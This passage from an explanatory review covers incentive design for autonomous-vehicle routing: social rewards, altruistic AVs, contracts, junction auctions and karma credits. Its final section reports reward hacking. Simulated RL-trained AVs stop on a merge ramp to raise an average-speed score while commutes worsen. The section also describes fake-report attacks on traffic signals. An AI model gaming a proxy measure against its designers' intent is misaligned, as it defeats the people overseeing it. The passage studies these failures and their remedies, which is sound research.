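*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study and gives a better test. It simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in the French town of Provins, each with four possible routes. After 300 days of human driving, AVs replaced some of the drivers and trained for 10,000 days. The researchers then measured trips over 100 more days. The remaining human drivers no longer learned, but picked each day's route at random, with probabilities based on their old habits.

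The next table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt changed after AVs were introduced, with AVs making up 40 percent of vehicles and β set to 0.1. Negative figures mean shorter trips.

| AVs with the social reward | Human drivers (%) | AVs (%) | All vehicles (%) | Extra simulation runs for m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.66 | −3.74 | −0.50 | 0 |
| All | +1.06 | −3.79 | −0.88 | 4.14 million |
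| Most influential 50% | +1.17 | −3.78 | −0.81 | 2.07 million |
| Most influential 40% | +1.25 | −3.78 | −0.76 | 1.66 million |
| Most influential 10% | +1.50 | −3.78 | −0.61 | 0.42 million |
| Random 10% | +1.60 | −3.75 | −0.54 | 0.42 million |

Selfish AVs made human drivers' trips about 1.7 percent longer than before the AVs came, and the social reward reduced this increase to 1.1 percent. Psarou and colleagues report that the AVs also did better with the social reward, but only by 0.05 percentage points, while results varied by about 0.7 points between repetitions. The effect may still be real, because they found slight gains for AVs in both towns and at several AV shares, but it is too small for passengers to notice.

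Putting more weight on other people's delay made the system as a whole perform worse. When this weight, β, rose from 0.1 to 0.2, human drivers gained another 0.1 points, but the AVs lost 1.3 and the system lost 0.5, leaving total travel time slightly higher than with selfish AVs. At 0.5, both the AVs and the system did even worse. In Provins, the system's results got worse at a weight of 1.

This is surprising, because a weight of 1 matches each AV's reward to total travel time. The cause is probably the learning itself, since the human drivers' habits were fixed and they couldn't have undone the benefit by changing routes. The delay m adds up small changes in about a thousand trips, and some of these changes may be due to chance, such as a car just missing a green light. A larger β amplifies this noise along with the useful information. If this explanation is right, a better algorithm could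 safely use a larger β, but on present evidence an operator would have to tune β for each city.

The calculation also takes a lot of computation. About 414 AVs each need one extra run for every day of training, or 4.14 million runs over 10,000 days. Psarou and colleagues therefore tried computing the delay only for the most influential AVs. To identify these AVs, they simulated 800,000 days with varied combinations of routes and calculated the average total travel time for each route a given AV might take. An AV gets a high score if those averages differ a lot, because its choice of route then has a large effect on total travel time.

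Using the social reward for only the top 40 percent of cars kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers. This took 2.46 million extra runs (including the 800,000 days needed for the ranking), about 40 percent fewer than before. The ranking does identify the cars that contribute more to the benefit, since the top 10 percent alone provided over a quarter of it, compared with a tenth for a random 10 percent.

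### When human drivers respond

Outside the simulation, human drivers may move into the space that considerate AVs leave. In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) calculated how much harm this can do, assuming that some cars are fully altruistic (β = 1) and the rest are selfish.

Suppose half of the traffic is AVs, and there are three roads. A motorway always takes 1 hour but is closed to AVs, as Californian freeways were to Waymo's taxis in November 2026. A short road takes 2x hours when a fraction x of all traffic is on it, and a detour always takes 1.9 hours. If everyone is selfish, the AVs use the short road, the human drivers use the motorway, and every trip takes 1 hour.

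An altruistic AV on the short road counts its own hour of travel plus the hour of delay it imposes on others, for a total of 2 hours, so it takes the detour. But as soon as the short road becomes quicker than the motorway, human drivers move onto it until it takes an hour again. The AVs now travel for 1.9 hours and the human drivers still travel for 1. The average trip is 45 percent longer, and no one's trip is shorter.

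Brown proves that the increase can reach 50 percent on roads where delay grows linearly with traffic, and 200 percent where delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. The harm is greatest when half of the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the altruistic share approaches zero or 100 percent. The same limits apply to marginal-cost tolls that some drivers ignore.

These are worst cases, and they depend on some cars being unable to use every road. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) proves that adding altruistic cars never increases total travel time if everyone can use every route and the network has no cross-links like Braess's shortcut. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2018) reports that even slight altruism can greatly reduce delay on parallel roads, and that average delay in a traffic simulation fell by a factor of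 four. That result compares the worst selfish equilibrium with the best altruistic one, so some of the improvement comes from reaching a better equilibrium, which selfish cars might also have done.

City streets have many cross-links, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (Yi and Wei, May 2026) gives conditions for a particular network rather than a worst case. Altruistic AVs can't increase total travel time if no route carries more human drivers than before the AVs came. If all routes take equally long when empty, the AVs have no effect, because under the usual delay formulas selfish and altruistic cars then rank the routes the same way.

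Yi and Wei also give an example of harm, on a version of Braess's network with an additional direct road. Before AVs are introduced, every trip takes 13.9 units of time, and nobody uses the direct road, which takes 18.3. An AV that switches to the direct road travels for 4.41 units longer. If human drivers kept to their routes, this would save them at least 4.89 units in total, more than the AV loses. But they change routes to use the space the AV has left, and their total saving is only 4.38 units, which doesn't make up for the AV's extra time.

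Total travel time therefore rises as the AV share grows from zero to about 5 percent, but only by about 0.1 percent in the model, far below Brown's worst case. When the direct road on the same network is quicker, total travel time generally falls as AVs are added.

A central dispatcher can make the same mistake. Yi and Wei prove that a dispatcher that takes the human drivers' routes as given reaches the same equilibrium as altruistic AVs choosing separately, if delay on each road grows linearly with traffic or in some other convex way. A dispatcher that predicted how the human drivers would respond would find that the direct road wasn't worth using.

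### Would a company choose this reward?

Psarou and colleagues conclude that AVs, human drivers and the whole system can all gain from the social reward. They compare a city where every AV adopts the reward with one where none does. Even if they are right, a company deciding alone can't rely on that comparison, because its rivals may not adopt the reward.

Suppose two equal companies use Pigou's roads. A considerate company counts the delay to all cars, while a selfish one counts only the delay to its own. The table gives the average trip time, in hours, for one company's passengers, assuming that two considerate companies would share the fast road equally.

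| | Rival is considerate | Rival is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Company is considerate | 0.75 | 1 |
| Company is selfish | 0.5 | 0.778 |

The considerate company tries to keep the fast road half full. Whenever the selfish company sends another car there, the considerate one withdraws a car, until all its passengers are on the slow road and all its rival's are on the fast one. The city still has the lowest possible average trip time, but the considerate company provides all of the benefit to the selfish one. Each company has shorter trips if it is selfish, whatever the other does, yet both do better when both are considerate (an average trip time of 0.75) than when both are selfish (0.778). Inventing a better reward does not remove this social dilemma.

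Hill and Brown found a related pattern among individual cars. On the networks their guarantee covers, selfish drivers' trips get shorter or stay the same as more of the other cars become altruistic, so the temptation to remain selfish persists.

In the Ingolstadt experiment, when only the most influential 10 percent of AVs used the social reward, their trips became 0.18 percent longer than before AVs joined the traffic, while the selfish AVs' trips became 4.21 percent shorter. Psarou and colleagues infer that AVs using the social reward may be individually worse off.

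That gap overstates how much cars lose by being considerate, because the two groups make different trips. If the influential cars had lost four points by adopting the reward, the average for all AVs should have dropped by about 0.4 points, unless gains by the other AVs offset the loss. Instead, it rose slightly. The influential cars may have had little to gain from automation under either reward. The random 10 percent are a fairer comparison. They saved 3.45 percent, while the selfish AVs saved 3.78 percent. That difference is small and less than the variation between runs, so the experiment can't settle whether a single owner would gain by switching back to the selfish reward. A better test would change one group's reward while keeping the same cars, trips and random draws.

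It also leaves out the alternative that a fleet operator would most likely consider, a reward that counts only the delay to its own cars. The study of the small network included this version, which worked about as well as the full social reward. In Saint-Arnoult, the AVs' total travel time fell by about half as much as with the full reward, while the total for all travellers rose by a second. These differences are too small to show which reward a company would prefer in a real city. But an operator that wants its AVs to stop delaying each other doesn't need a reward that counts delay to human drivers.

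With a weight of 0.1, being considerate seems to lengthen a fleet's own trips so little that a company might accept it to keep good relations with a city. The company would have less reason to accept a larger weight if passengers noticed the longer trips and a rival offered shorter ones. A toll on every company reduces this problem because a selfish fleet then pays for the delay it causes, but it also gives companies a reason to game whatever measure of delay the city uses.

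## Contracts, auctions and credits for right of way

With a toll, drivers pay the city for the delay they cause. They could instead pay each other, so that someone in a hurry goes first and compensates whoever waits. A junction could also auction its crossing times, or cars could trade turns using credits that they earn by yielding and can't buy.

### Paying to be let in

A car at the end of a ramp will wait 20 seconds for a gap unless a car on the motorway makes room, which would delay the motorway car by 3 seconds. Suppose a second is worth one cent to each. The motorway car gains nothing by making room, so it doesn't, and the ramp car loses time worth 20 cents to save the motorway car time worth 3 cents. If the ramp car pays 5 cents for a gap, the motorway car ends up 2 cents better off and the ramp car 15 cents better off. Any price between 3 and 20 cents benefits both.

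The offer has to be binding. Once the ramp car has merged, it has no reason to pay, and if it pays beforehand, the motorway car has no reason to make room. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studies binding offers between learning agents. One agent proposes a contract, a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on what they do. If all the others accept, the transfers happen automatically; otherwise there are none. A motorway car that has accepted can still close the gap, but then it doesn't get the 5 cents.

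Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts lead selfish agents to the highest possible total reward in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning one in which no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out. The proof uses a contract that makes departing from the group's best plan unprofitable. The proposer leaves the others no worse off than without a contract and keeps the rest of the gain, so it earns the most when the total is largest. In the merge, the ramp car would offer barely more than 3 cents if it proposed the contract, while the motorway car would demand almost 20 cents if it were the proposer.

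The theorem requires that the agents observe everything relevant to the game, that the set of possible contracts is rich enough, that someone enforces the transfers, and that only one agent proposes contracts. If several agents can propose, one may use its own contract to strengthen its position when it refuses another's, and the outcome can fall short of the optimum. Christoffersen and colleagues warn that contracts can produce unfair results. Designers can limit the transfers, but this may reduce the total gain.

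A contract between two cars can also harm cars that aren't part of it. If ten cars behind the motorway car each lose 2 seconds when it makes room, the total loss is 23 cents, more than the 20 cents the ramp car saves. The two cars would still make the deal. The theorem rules this out only by treating everyone affected as a player in the game, which would mean asking all ten followers for their consent within a few seconds.

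Fleet operators could agree on terms in advance instead. In the earlier example, a company that drives boldly saves its own passengers 20 seconds per trip and delays its rival's passengers by 30. If a company had to pay its rival the value of 25 seconds for every bold trip, neither would gain by driving boldly, and both would avoid the 10-second loss. They would need a definition of bold driving that they could check in the cars' records.

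### Learning to use contracts

An agent can't judge a contract until it knows how the others will behave under it. Early in training, a good contract may look worthless because the other agents haven't learned to respond to it, and the proposer may stop offering it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. For the first nine tenths of the episodes, the program picks contracts at random and the agents learn how to act under each. The program then freezes that behaviour, and the agents spend the last tenth learning which contracts to propose and accept.

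The researchers tested this method in a driving game called Emergency Merge, with two, four or eight vehicles. The ambulance loses 100 points each time step, and each ordinary car loses 1 point. So with seven cars and an ambulance, saving the ambulance one step is worth delaying all seven cars by 14 steps. The contract is a number between 0 and 100 that sets the size of the payment.

Across five training runs, agents with contracts earned significantly more in total than agents trained separately, and about as much as agents trained jointly. The merge is fairly simple, so ordinary training worked about as well as the two-stage method. The two-stage method helped more in harder games about shared resources.

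The game tests the method and isn't a proposal for real ambulances, which already have legal priority and shouldn't have to pay for it. The program also enforces every payment and knows where every vehicle is. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) shows that when agents see only part of the game, a richer set of contracts still leads to higher total reward, but isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum. *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, 2024) applies contracts to agents based on language models and adds a mechanism for judging whether they have kept the terms.

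### Reserving a path through a junction

Kurt Dresner and Peter Stone proposed a junction without traffic lights in 2004. An approaching car sends a request to reserve a path through the junction at a particular time. A program called the intersection manager divides the junction into small squares and checks whether each square on the path will be free when the car needs it. If any square is taken, the car has to request another time. Many versions serve cars in order of arrival, regardless of how urgent each trip is.

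Matteo Vasirani and Sascha Ossowski added a bid to the request. A car needs its whole path, so it bids for all the squares together, and several cars can win at once if their paths don't conflict. Choosing the best set of winners quickly is hard when there are many bids, as Censi, Bolognani and colleagues (2019) note in *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee*. According to *Agreement Technologies for Coordination in Smart Cities* (2024), the manager has to collect the bids and choose the winners within a set time. Winners pay what they bid, so drivers have a reason to bid less than the crossing is worth to them.

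In *A Market-Inspired Approach for Intersection Management in Urban Road Traffic Networks* (2014), each junction also has a minimum price that follows demand. If a junction is set to serve 20 cars from one road and 25 drivers want to cross, demand is 25% too high, so the price rises by 25%, for example from 10 cents to 12.5. If only 15 want to cross, the price falls from 10 cents to 7.5. Like a toll, the minimum price encourages drivers to use quieter junctions.

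### An auction with three cars

Suppose three cars want the same crossing slot, which is worth 9 cents to car A, 6 to B and 2 to C. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so if each car bids what the slot is worth to it, A crosses and pays 6. Bidding more than 9 wouldn't change A's price, and bidding less than 6 would lose A a slot worth 3 cents more than it costs. B could win by bidding 10, but would then pay 9 for something worth 6. Each car does best by bidding what the slot is worth to it, whatever the others bid.

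Now suppose all three cars cross one after another, and each turn spent waiting costs A 9 cents, B 6 cents and C 2 cents. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule extends the second-price auction to this case. Cars cross in order from highest bid to lowest, and each pays for the delay it causes the cars behind it. A delays B and C by one turn each, so it pays 6 + 2 = 8 cents, and B pays 2 cents for delaying C by one turn. The last column shows the average cost if the cars drew lots for the order.

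| | Turns waited | Waiting cost (cents) | Payment (cents) | Waiting cost plus payment | Average cost with lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 17 |

The auction saves no time, because the cars wait three turns in total whatever the order. But it makes the cars with the lowest waiting costs wait longest, which cuts the total waiting cost from 17 cents to 10. As with tolls, who benefits depends on what happens to the money. If the manager keeps the 10 cents paid in the auction, only A is better off than with drawing lots, but if the manager divides the money equally, all three cars are.

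### When more cars arrive

The VCG rule assumes that all the bidders are present from the start. Suppose D, which loses 8 cents for each turn it waits, arrives just after A has crossed and goes ahead of B, so B has to wait a second turn. If B had bid 8.5 cents, it would have stayed ahead of D and still paid 2 cents, because the rule charged it only for delaying C. B therefore has a reason to overstate its loss from waiting.

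In *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020) simulated a four-lane junction and found that drivers could gain by bidding too high, although their introduction says drivers would bid too low. They designed a payment that also counts the expected delay to cars that haven't arrived yet. In the simulations, drivers valued their time at between $5 and $10 an hour, each crossing took one second, and each run served a million cars.

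In a three-lane example, a driver who values time at $7 an hour reaches the front of a lane when one higher bidder is waiting in another. If the driver bids truthfully, the wait averages 1.25 seconds and the driver pays 0.45 cents, while the lowest possible bid would lengthen the wait to 4.12 seconds. In the four-lane simulations, average waits fell steadily as bids rose. The lowest bidders' waits grew very steeply when more than one car per second wanted to cross, because new arrivals kept going ahead of them.

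Waiting times at the junction were the same under the new payment rule as under the ordinary VCG rule, because both rules serve cars in order of their bids and the researchers assumed honest bids in the comparison.

The calculations could also take too long. A version that treats all lanes alike took about 0.01 seconds per car with four lanes and nearly 0.1 with eight. A more accurate version that accounts for some lanes being busier than others took just under 0.1 seconds with four lanes, over 10 with six and over 1,000 with eight.

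### Queues and fleets

In the auction that Rey and colleagues designed, only the car at the front of each lane can bid. Suppose waiting costs the front car 2 cents per turn and each of the ten cars behind it 5 cents. Their lane still goes after a single car in another lane that loses 9 cents per turn. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) notes that even a driver with unlimited funds has to wait for slower and possibly poorer drivers in front.

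Another approach lets a whole lane bid together. Rey and colleagues describe a 2013 proposal by Carlino and colleagues in which the winners split the second-highest bid in proportion to their own bids. If three cars bid 5 cents each and beat a lane that bid 9 cents, each pays 3 cents. If one of them had bid only 1 cent, the lane would still have won with 11 cents, and that car would have paid about 0.8 cents. Rey and colleagues classify this method as truthful when all the bidders are known, but under the payments they describe, a car can save money by bidding less and relying on the others in its lane.

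In *Metering traffic flows for perimeter control through auction-based signalling using connected vehicles* (2025), queued cars near a traffic light bid for the next green phase in a second-price auction. Their bids rise as they wait, so a lane that keeps losing becomes more likely to win.

A company with several cars at a junction has other reasons not to bid truthfully. Suppose it owns A and B in the three-car example. If both bid truthfully, they pay 10 cents and B loses another 6 cents by waiting, so the company loses 16 cents in total. But 6 of the 10 cents are a charge for delaying the company's own car. If B bids just over 2 cents, it still goes second, and the company's total loss falls to about 12 cents.

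The company doesn't even need to know what C will bid. If B bids nothing, it crosses last and loses 12 cents, but A now pays only 2, so the company's total is 14, still less than with truthful bids. This order is worse for the group because the total waiting cost rises from 10 cents to 14. The manager could prevent this by treating the company as one bidder and charging it only the 4 cents of delay that its cars cause C, but the manager would have to know who owns each car.

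*Allocating Corrective Control to Mitigate Multi-agent Safety Violations Under Private Preferences* (2026) uses a VCG auction to decide how much each vehicle should change course to avoid a collision. Vehicles that pay more have to swerve or brake less. The vehicles respond repeatedly to one another's bids to settle each one's share, so the auction must finish well before they run out of time to act.

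### Credits that money can't buy

Censi and colleagues propose that cars bid with credits called karma. When two cars meet at a junction, each bids any amount up to its balance. The higher bidder goes first and gives the credits it bid to the other car. If a car with 6 credits bids 3 and a car with 4 bids 1, the first goes ahead and their balances become 3 and 7. Credits only move between cars, so the total stays the same, and each car's balance is capped. A car in no hurry has a reason to yield, because it earns credits it can use when it is in a hurry. A car that gave no weight to the future would always bid its whole balance.

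*A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) explains why repetition matters. Without money or credits, every driver who is asked how urgent their trip is will claim the maximum. The paper cites a 1980 theorem by Aanund Hylland about one-off decisions with at least three possible outcomes. The theorem implies that a rule which gives everyone a reason to be honest, and never misses a chance to help someone without hurting anyone else, must pick a person at random and give them what they want most.

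In Censi and colleagues' model, a car is either urgent, and loses U by waiting, or not urgent, and loses nothing. The probability of being urgent is p. If a coin toss decides which of two cars waits, the average loss per encounter is pU. If a controller always lets the urgent car through, an urgent car has to wait only when both are urgent, so the average loss is p²U. With one car in ten urgent, that is 90 percent lower than with the coin toss. Censi and colleagues calculated how selfish cars would bid at equilibrium and found that their total loss was very close to the controller's, provided the cars gave enough weight to the future.

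The possible gain is smaller if everyone minds waiting at least a little. If an ordinary car loses 1 by waiting and an urgent one loses 5, the average loss is 1.4 with the coin toss and 1.04 with the perfect controller, or 26 percent less.

Karma can also spread delays more fairly. Rey and colleagues report that a centralized strategy in the 2019 study was less fair than some of the karma equilibria. A car that yielded at its last five junctions probably has credits to spend, whereas a controller that minimizes only total cost doesn't take those waits into account.

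Elokda and colleagues measure fairness by long-run Nash welfare, the product of everyone's long-run benefits. If one driver counts every benefit double, the product doubles for every arrangement, so the best arrangement stays the same. Someone who always values time more highly, for instance because of a higher income, therefore gets no extra priority. Neither does a nurse whose delays really do always matter more. They prove that karma equilibria maximize this measure under certain conditions.

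They also describe a karma scheme for motorway priority lanes. Drivers bid credits each day, the highest bidders use the lane, and the system redistributes the credits they spend among all users. *CARMA* (2022) applies a similar scheme to rush-hour traffic at a bottleneck and claims that it produces more equal results across income groups than tolls or tradable credits do. It concedes that the bidding would be hard to implement and less intuitive for commuters than other policies.

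### What a fleet could do with karma

These models treat every car as a separate user with its own balance. A company that pooled its cars' credits could have empty cars yield and let cars with passengers spend the credits earned. This would be sensible, because an empty car has no passengers to delay. But the company could also sell priority to its passengers, who would then be buying it with money again, although nobody had sold a credit. If every car received 10 credits a day, a fleet of 100 cars would have 1,000 and could bid 50 on each of 20 premium rides, five times what a private driver gets in a day.

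Banning transfers between cars wouldn't fully prevent this, because the company could send its highest-paying customers the cars with the most credits. It would also have a reason to own more cars if each one came with an allowance. *CARMA* mentions a precedent in China, where restricting driving by licence plate led wealthy people to buy additional cars. A city could instead give credits to people, who would use them in whatever car they took. Empty cars would then have no credits to spend, but the system would have to identify who was in each car.

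A city can also reward drivers at junctions without money or credits. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) proposes recording earlier arrival times at autonomous junctions for cars on routes the city wants to encourage, so that they wait less. This can influence route choice where much of a trip is spent waiting at junctions. It would hardly help on Pigou's two roads, where the right toll is worth half an hour. *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows* (2025) builds fairness into the crossing schedule and examines how much this reduces efficiency.

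### Enforcement, human drivers and wealth

| | Contracts | Auctions | Karma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | A payment system and someone who can check how the cars drove | The intersection manager | A shared record of balances, plus someone who makes the losing car wait |
| What cars communicate | Offer, acceptance and evidence of what they did | Path, time and bid | Bid and balance |
| Can human drivers take part | Only if software negotiates for them | Yes, if software bids and a signal shows when to go | Yes, on the same conditions |
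| Can rich users buy priority | Yes, from the people who wait | Yes, from whoever runs the junction | Not directly, but a fleet could sell it |

Censi and colleagues say that cars could keep karma accounts on a blockchain, without a third party. The blockchain could transfer karma between cars, but a human driver who lost the bidding could still go first. Individual signals like those on motorway ramps could show human drivers when to cross, and police or cameras would have to enforce them. A daily bid for a priority lane is easier for people to use because they decide once per trip instead of at every junction.

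Auctions also measure urgency by how much people will pay, which depends partly on how much money they have. A wealthy driver on a leisurely trip may bid more to save a minute than a cleaner who will lose a shift by arriving late. Under a contract, the cleaner at least receives the payment for waiting, but in the auctions described here the manager collects it, and the cleaner benefits only if the manager spends it well.

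The evidence for contracts, junction auctions and karma discussed here comes from proofs and simulations, but cities have already tried charging for access to less crowded roads. New York introduced its congestion charge in January 2025, more than 70 years after the economist William Vickrey first worked on the idea, according to Elokda and colleagues. The peak price was $9 instead of the $15 originally proposed. Opponents argued that the charge would hurt small businesses and poorer people who depend on driving. Toll express lanes in California and other states, which critics call "Lexus lanes", have been less controversial because drivers who don't pay can still use the ordinary lanes beside them. Drivers wouldn't have that alternative at a junction that auctioned every crossing.

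## How incentives are misspecified or gamed

A toll or training reward based on delay works only if it measures delay correctly. A self-driving car trained on the wrong measure can slow traffic while its score rises, even if its designers want short trips for everyone. Companies and drivers can also learn what a rule measures and improve their results on it without driving any better.

### The car that stopped on the ramp

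Suppose a designer wants short commutes and rewards an AV for the average speed of all nearby cars, including itself. Ten cars are near a motorway merge, with the AV on the ramp. If the AV merges, the others make room and all ten drive at 20 m/s, so the average is 20 m/s. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine drive at 30 m/s and the average is 27 m/s. The AV therefore gets a higher reward for stopping, even though it never reaches its destination.

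Average commute times show the problem only after a delay. If the stretch is 1,200 metres long, ten merging cars take 60 seconds each. When the AV stops, the other nine take 40 seconds each, and the average for all ten exceeds 60 seconds only after the AV has been stuck for four minutes. A city that averaged only completed trips would record 40 seconds, because it would never count the stuck car.

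Holding a car on a ramp is sometimes worthwhile. If the AV waits 20 seconds for a gap and then needs 40 seconds like everyone else, the average trip takes 42 seconds. Many American motorways have traffic lights on their ramps to hold cars, a practice *sumoITScontrol* (2026) traces to Chicago in the 1960s. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much time the ramp car loses, which average speed doesn't measure.

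In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained AVs on a flawed reward and then scored them on the true goal, short commutes with little acceleration. The AVs drove among simulated human drivers in Flow, a simulator built on SUMO, and controlled only their own acceleration. The paper distinguishes three kinds of flaw. In misweighting, the reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions. In an ontological error, it measures the wrong thing, such as speed instead of commute time. In an error of scope, it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time.

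| Flaw in the traffic reward | Kind | Did the true score fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of very different sizes to see how the harm depended on ability. With the speed reward, AVs controlled by small networks merged and slowed the motorway slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the AVs on the ramp, so the flawed score jumped and the true one collapsed. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this. Finer control of acceleration also lowered the true score in the traffic simulations, while the flawed score stayed about the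 same.

Nobody in this example is selfish, and the AV's own passenger loses the most. That passenger would complain to a taxi company within minutes, but a reward that added three minutes to every tenth trip could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Attempts to fix the reward

The obvious fix is to count commute time, but designers often don't know in advance what they have left out. Ibork and colleagues foresaw that a merging AV might stand still, so they penalize it for doing so, and more heavily as the AV nears the end of the lane. Other researchers have looked for methods that work when the designer doesn't know what is wrong with the reward.

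*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) observes that average speed is a sensible measure while people drive normally, since higher speeds went with shorter commutes in simulated human-like driving. The relationship broke down when the AVs began doing things human drivers hardly ever do, such as stopping on a ramp indefinitely. Checking the reward against ordinary traffic data would therefore not have exposed the flaw.

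Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward when the AVs get into situations that human-like drivers rarely get into. For each combination of situation and action, they compare how often it occurs under the trained AV (p) and under human-like driving (q). The penalty is proportional to the square root of

χ² = the average of (p/q − 1),

taken over everything the trained AV does. If the AV brakes 12 percent of the time and human-like drivers brake 10 percent of the time, the root is about 0.07. If it stands on the ramp 20 percent of the time and they do so 0.1 percent of the time, the root is about 6.3, or 94 times as large. The AV can still make small improvements, but strange behaviour becomes expensive.

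In the on-ramp simulation, human-like driving scored 2,280 on the true goal, where lower is better. AVs trained on average speed alone scored 57,380, about 25 times as high. AVs trained with the best version of the penalty scored 1,150, close to the 930 of AVs trained on the true goal. These are medians of five training runs. Another version of the penalty had a median of 1,340, but its results varied so widely that at least one run must have gone badly wrong.

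Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the penalty strength that gave the best true score, which a designer who lacked the true goal couldn't calculate. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that AVs trained with the penalty still entered some situations that the human-like drivers never did, because the program that estimated how the two differed hadn't been trained enough. Their own method trains the AV to do well under the worst of all possible goals that have a given correlation with the flawed reward in ordinary driving. They report better worst-case results in traffic and the other settings they tested. The guarantee covers only situations that also arise in ordinary driving, so it doesn't extend to anything entirely new that an AV might try.

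People can also correct a reward by comparing examples. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method in which a judge picks the better of two drives, one by an AV trained on the flawed reward and one by a human-like driver. The method uses these choices to learn a correction, which mostly lowers the reward for behaviour that the original overrated. The AV then trains again, and the process repeats. In traffic, the method matched the best alternative without significantly beating it, but its results were steadier. The judge was a program that had access to the true goal. A human judge would have to notice the car on the ramp, which is easy in a short clip but hard in a day of city traffic.

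Language models may soon write many of these rewards. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 write rewards from descriptions of two traffic goals. They scored how closely the rewards' ranking of 500 simulated drives matched the true goals' ranking, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Goal and description | Model writes the reward directly | Model compares imagined drives |
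|---|---|---|
| Speed and safe distances, realistic description | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Speed and safe distances, very detailed description | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Average speed, realistic description | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average speed, very detailed description | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The model almost perfectly reproduced the average-speed goal, which had led AVs to block the ramp. It did badly on the goal that balances speed against safety, even when given a more detailed description than a person could be expected to write. Designers will therefore probably get a flawed goal like average speed if they ask for it, but may not get a sensible compromise between speed and safety.

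### False reports

A coordinating system that relies on data from cars gives the companies running them a reason to falsify it. For example, if a traffic light gives more green time to the approach with the longest reported queue, a company could report cars that don't exist, or report its cars as already waiting when they are still a street away.

The best evidence on false position reports comes from simulated attacks. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) studied a junction in Cologne whose signals were trained to respond to reported queues. Inflated reports from one approach raised the average wait from about 5 seconds to about 15. Most of the extra delay fell on the other approaches, while waits on the false reporter's own approach barely changed. A company would therefore gain mainly if its rivals' cars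 were on the other roads. For a different kind of signal control, *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks* (2020) found that false vehicle data raised total delay by 19 to 23 percent. Neither study shows that a fleet operator has done this, and an operator could lose its licence if caught.

A city can check reports against cameras or road sensors, but it has to pay for the equipment. It can also use software to screen out implausible reports, but this may discard true ones. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks* (2017) tested several screening methods in simulation. One of them caused more delay than no screening at one traffic level when few reports were false, though another reduced delay at every level tested.

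Urgency is hard to check because no sensor can measure how much a passenger minds waiting. In *Pay for Intersection Priority* (Lin and Jabari, 2020), cars that gain time at a junction pay the cars that lose it. In the paper's simulations, exaggerating urgency always helped a car when there were no payments, but honest reports did best once cars had to pay.

A simplified example suggests that this protection might fail against fleet operators. Car B arrived first, and going first is worth 4 cents to B and 10 cents to car A. If they trade at the midpoint of these values, A pays B 7 cents and each gains 3. If B claims that its turn is worth 8 cents, it receives 9 and gains 5. But if it claims 12, there is no trade, and B loses the 3 cents it would have gained by being honest. Exaggerating is therefore risky for a driver who doesn't know A's value, but a fleet operator with records of thousands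 of trades could often guess how much it can exaggerate without losing the trade. Such payments also favour richer passengers, as do the contracts in the previous section.

An AV could also gain by lying about its destination. If a city sends stadium traffic around the ring road, an AV going to the stadium could claim to be going to the theatre next door, get the direct street, and turn off to the stadium at the last junction. The evidence on countermeasures is theoretical. *Asymptotically Truthful Equilibrium Selection in Large Congestion Games* (2013) and *Inducing Approximately Optimal Flow Using Truthful Mediators* (2015) design route advisers that add randomness to their calculations. Any one traveller's report then has almost no effect on the advice that others get, and lying gains the traveller very little. The drawback is that the routes are only approximately optimal.

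Those proofs concern many small travellers. A fleet operator that misreports a thousand destinations at once can shift traffic noticeably, so the proofs don't settle how it would behave. The same doubt applies to the numerical test in *Incentive-based Decentralized Routing for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles using Information Propagation* (2021). In that test, one car could expect no gain from misreporting how much it valued time, but the other 159 cars' reports were random rather than coordinated.

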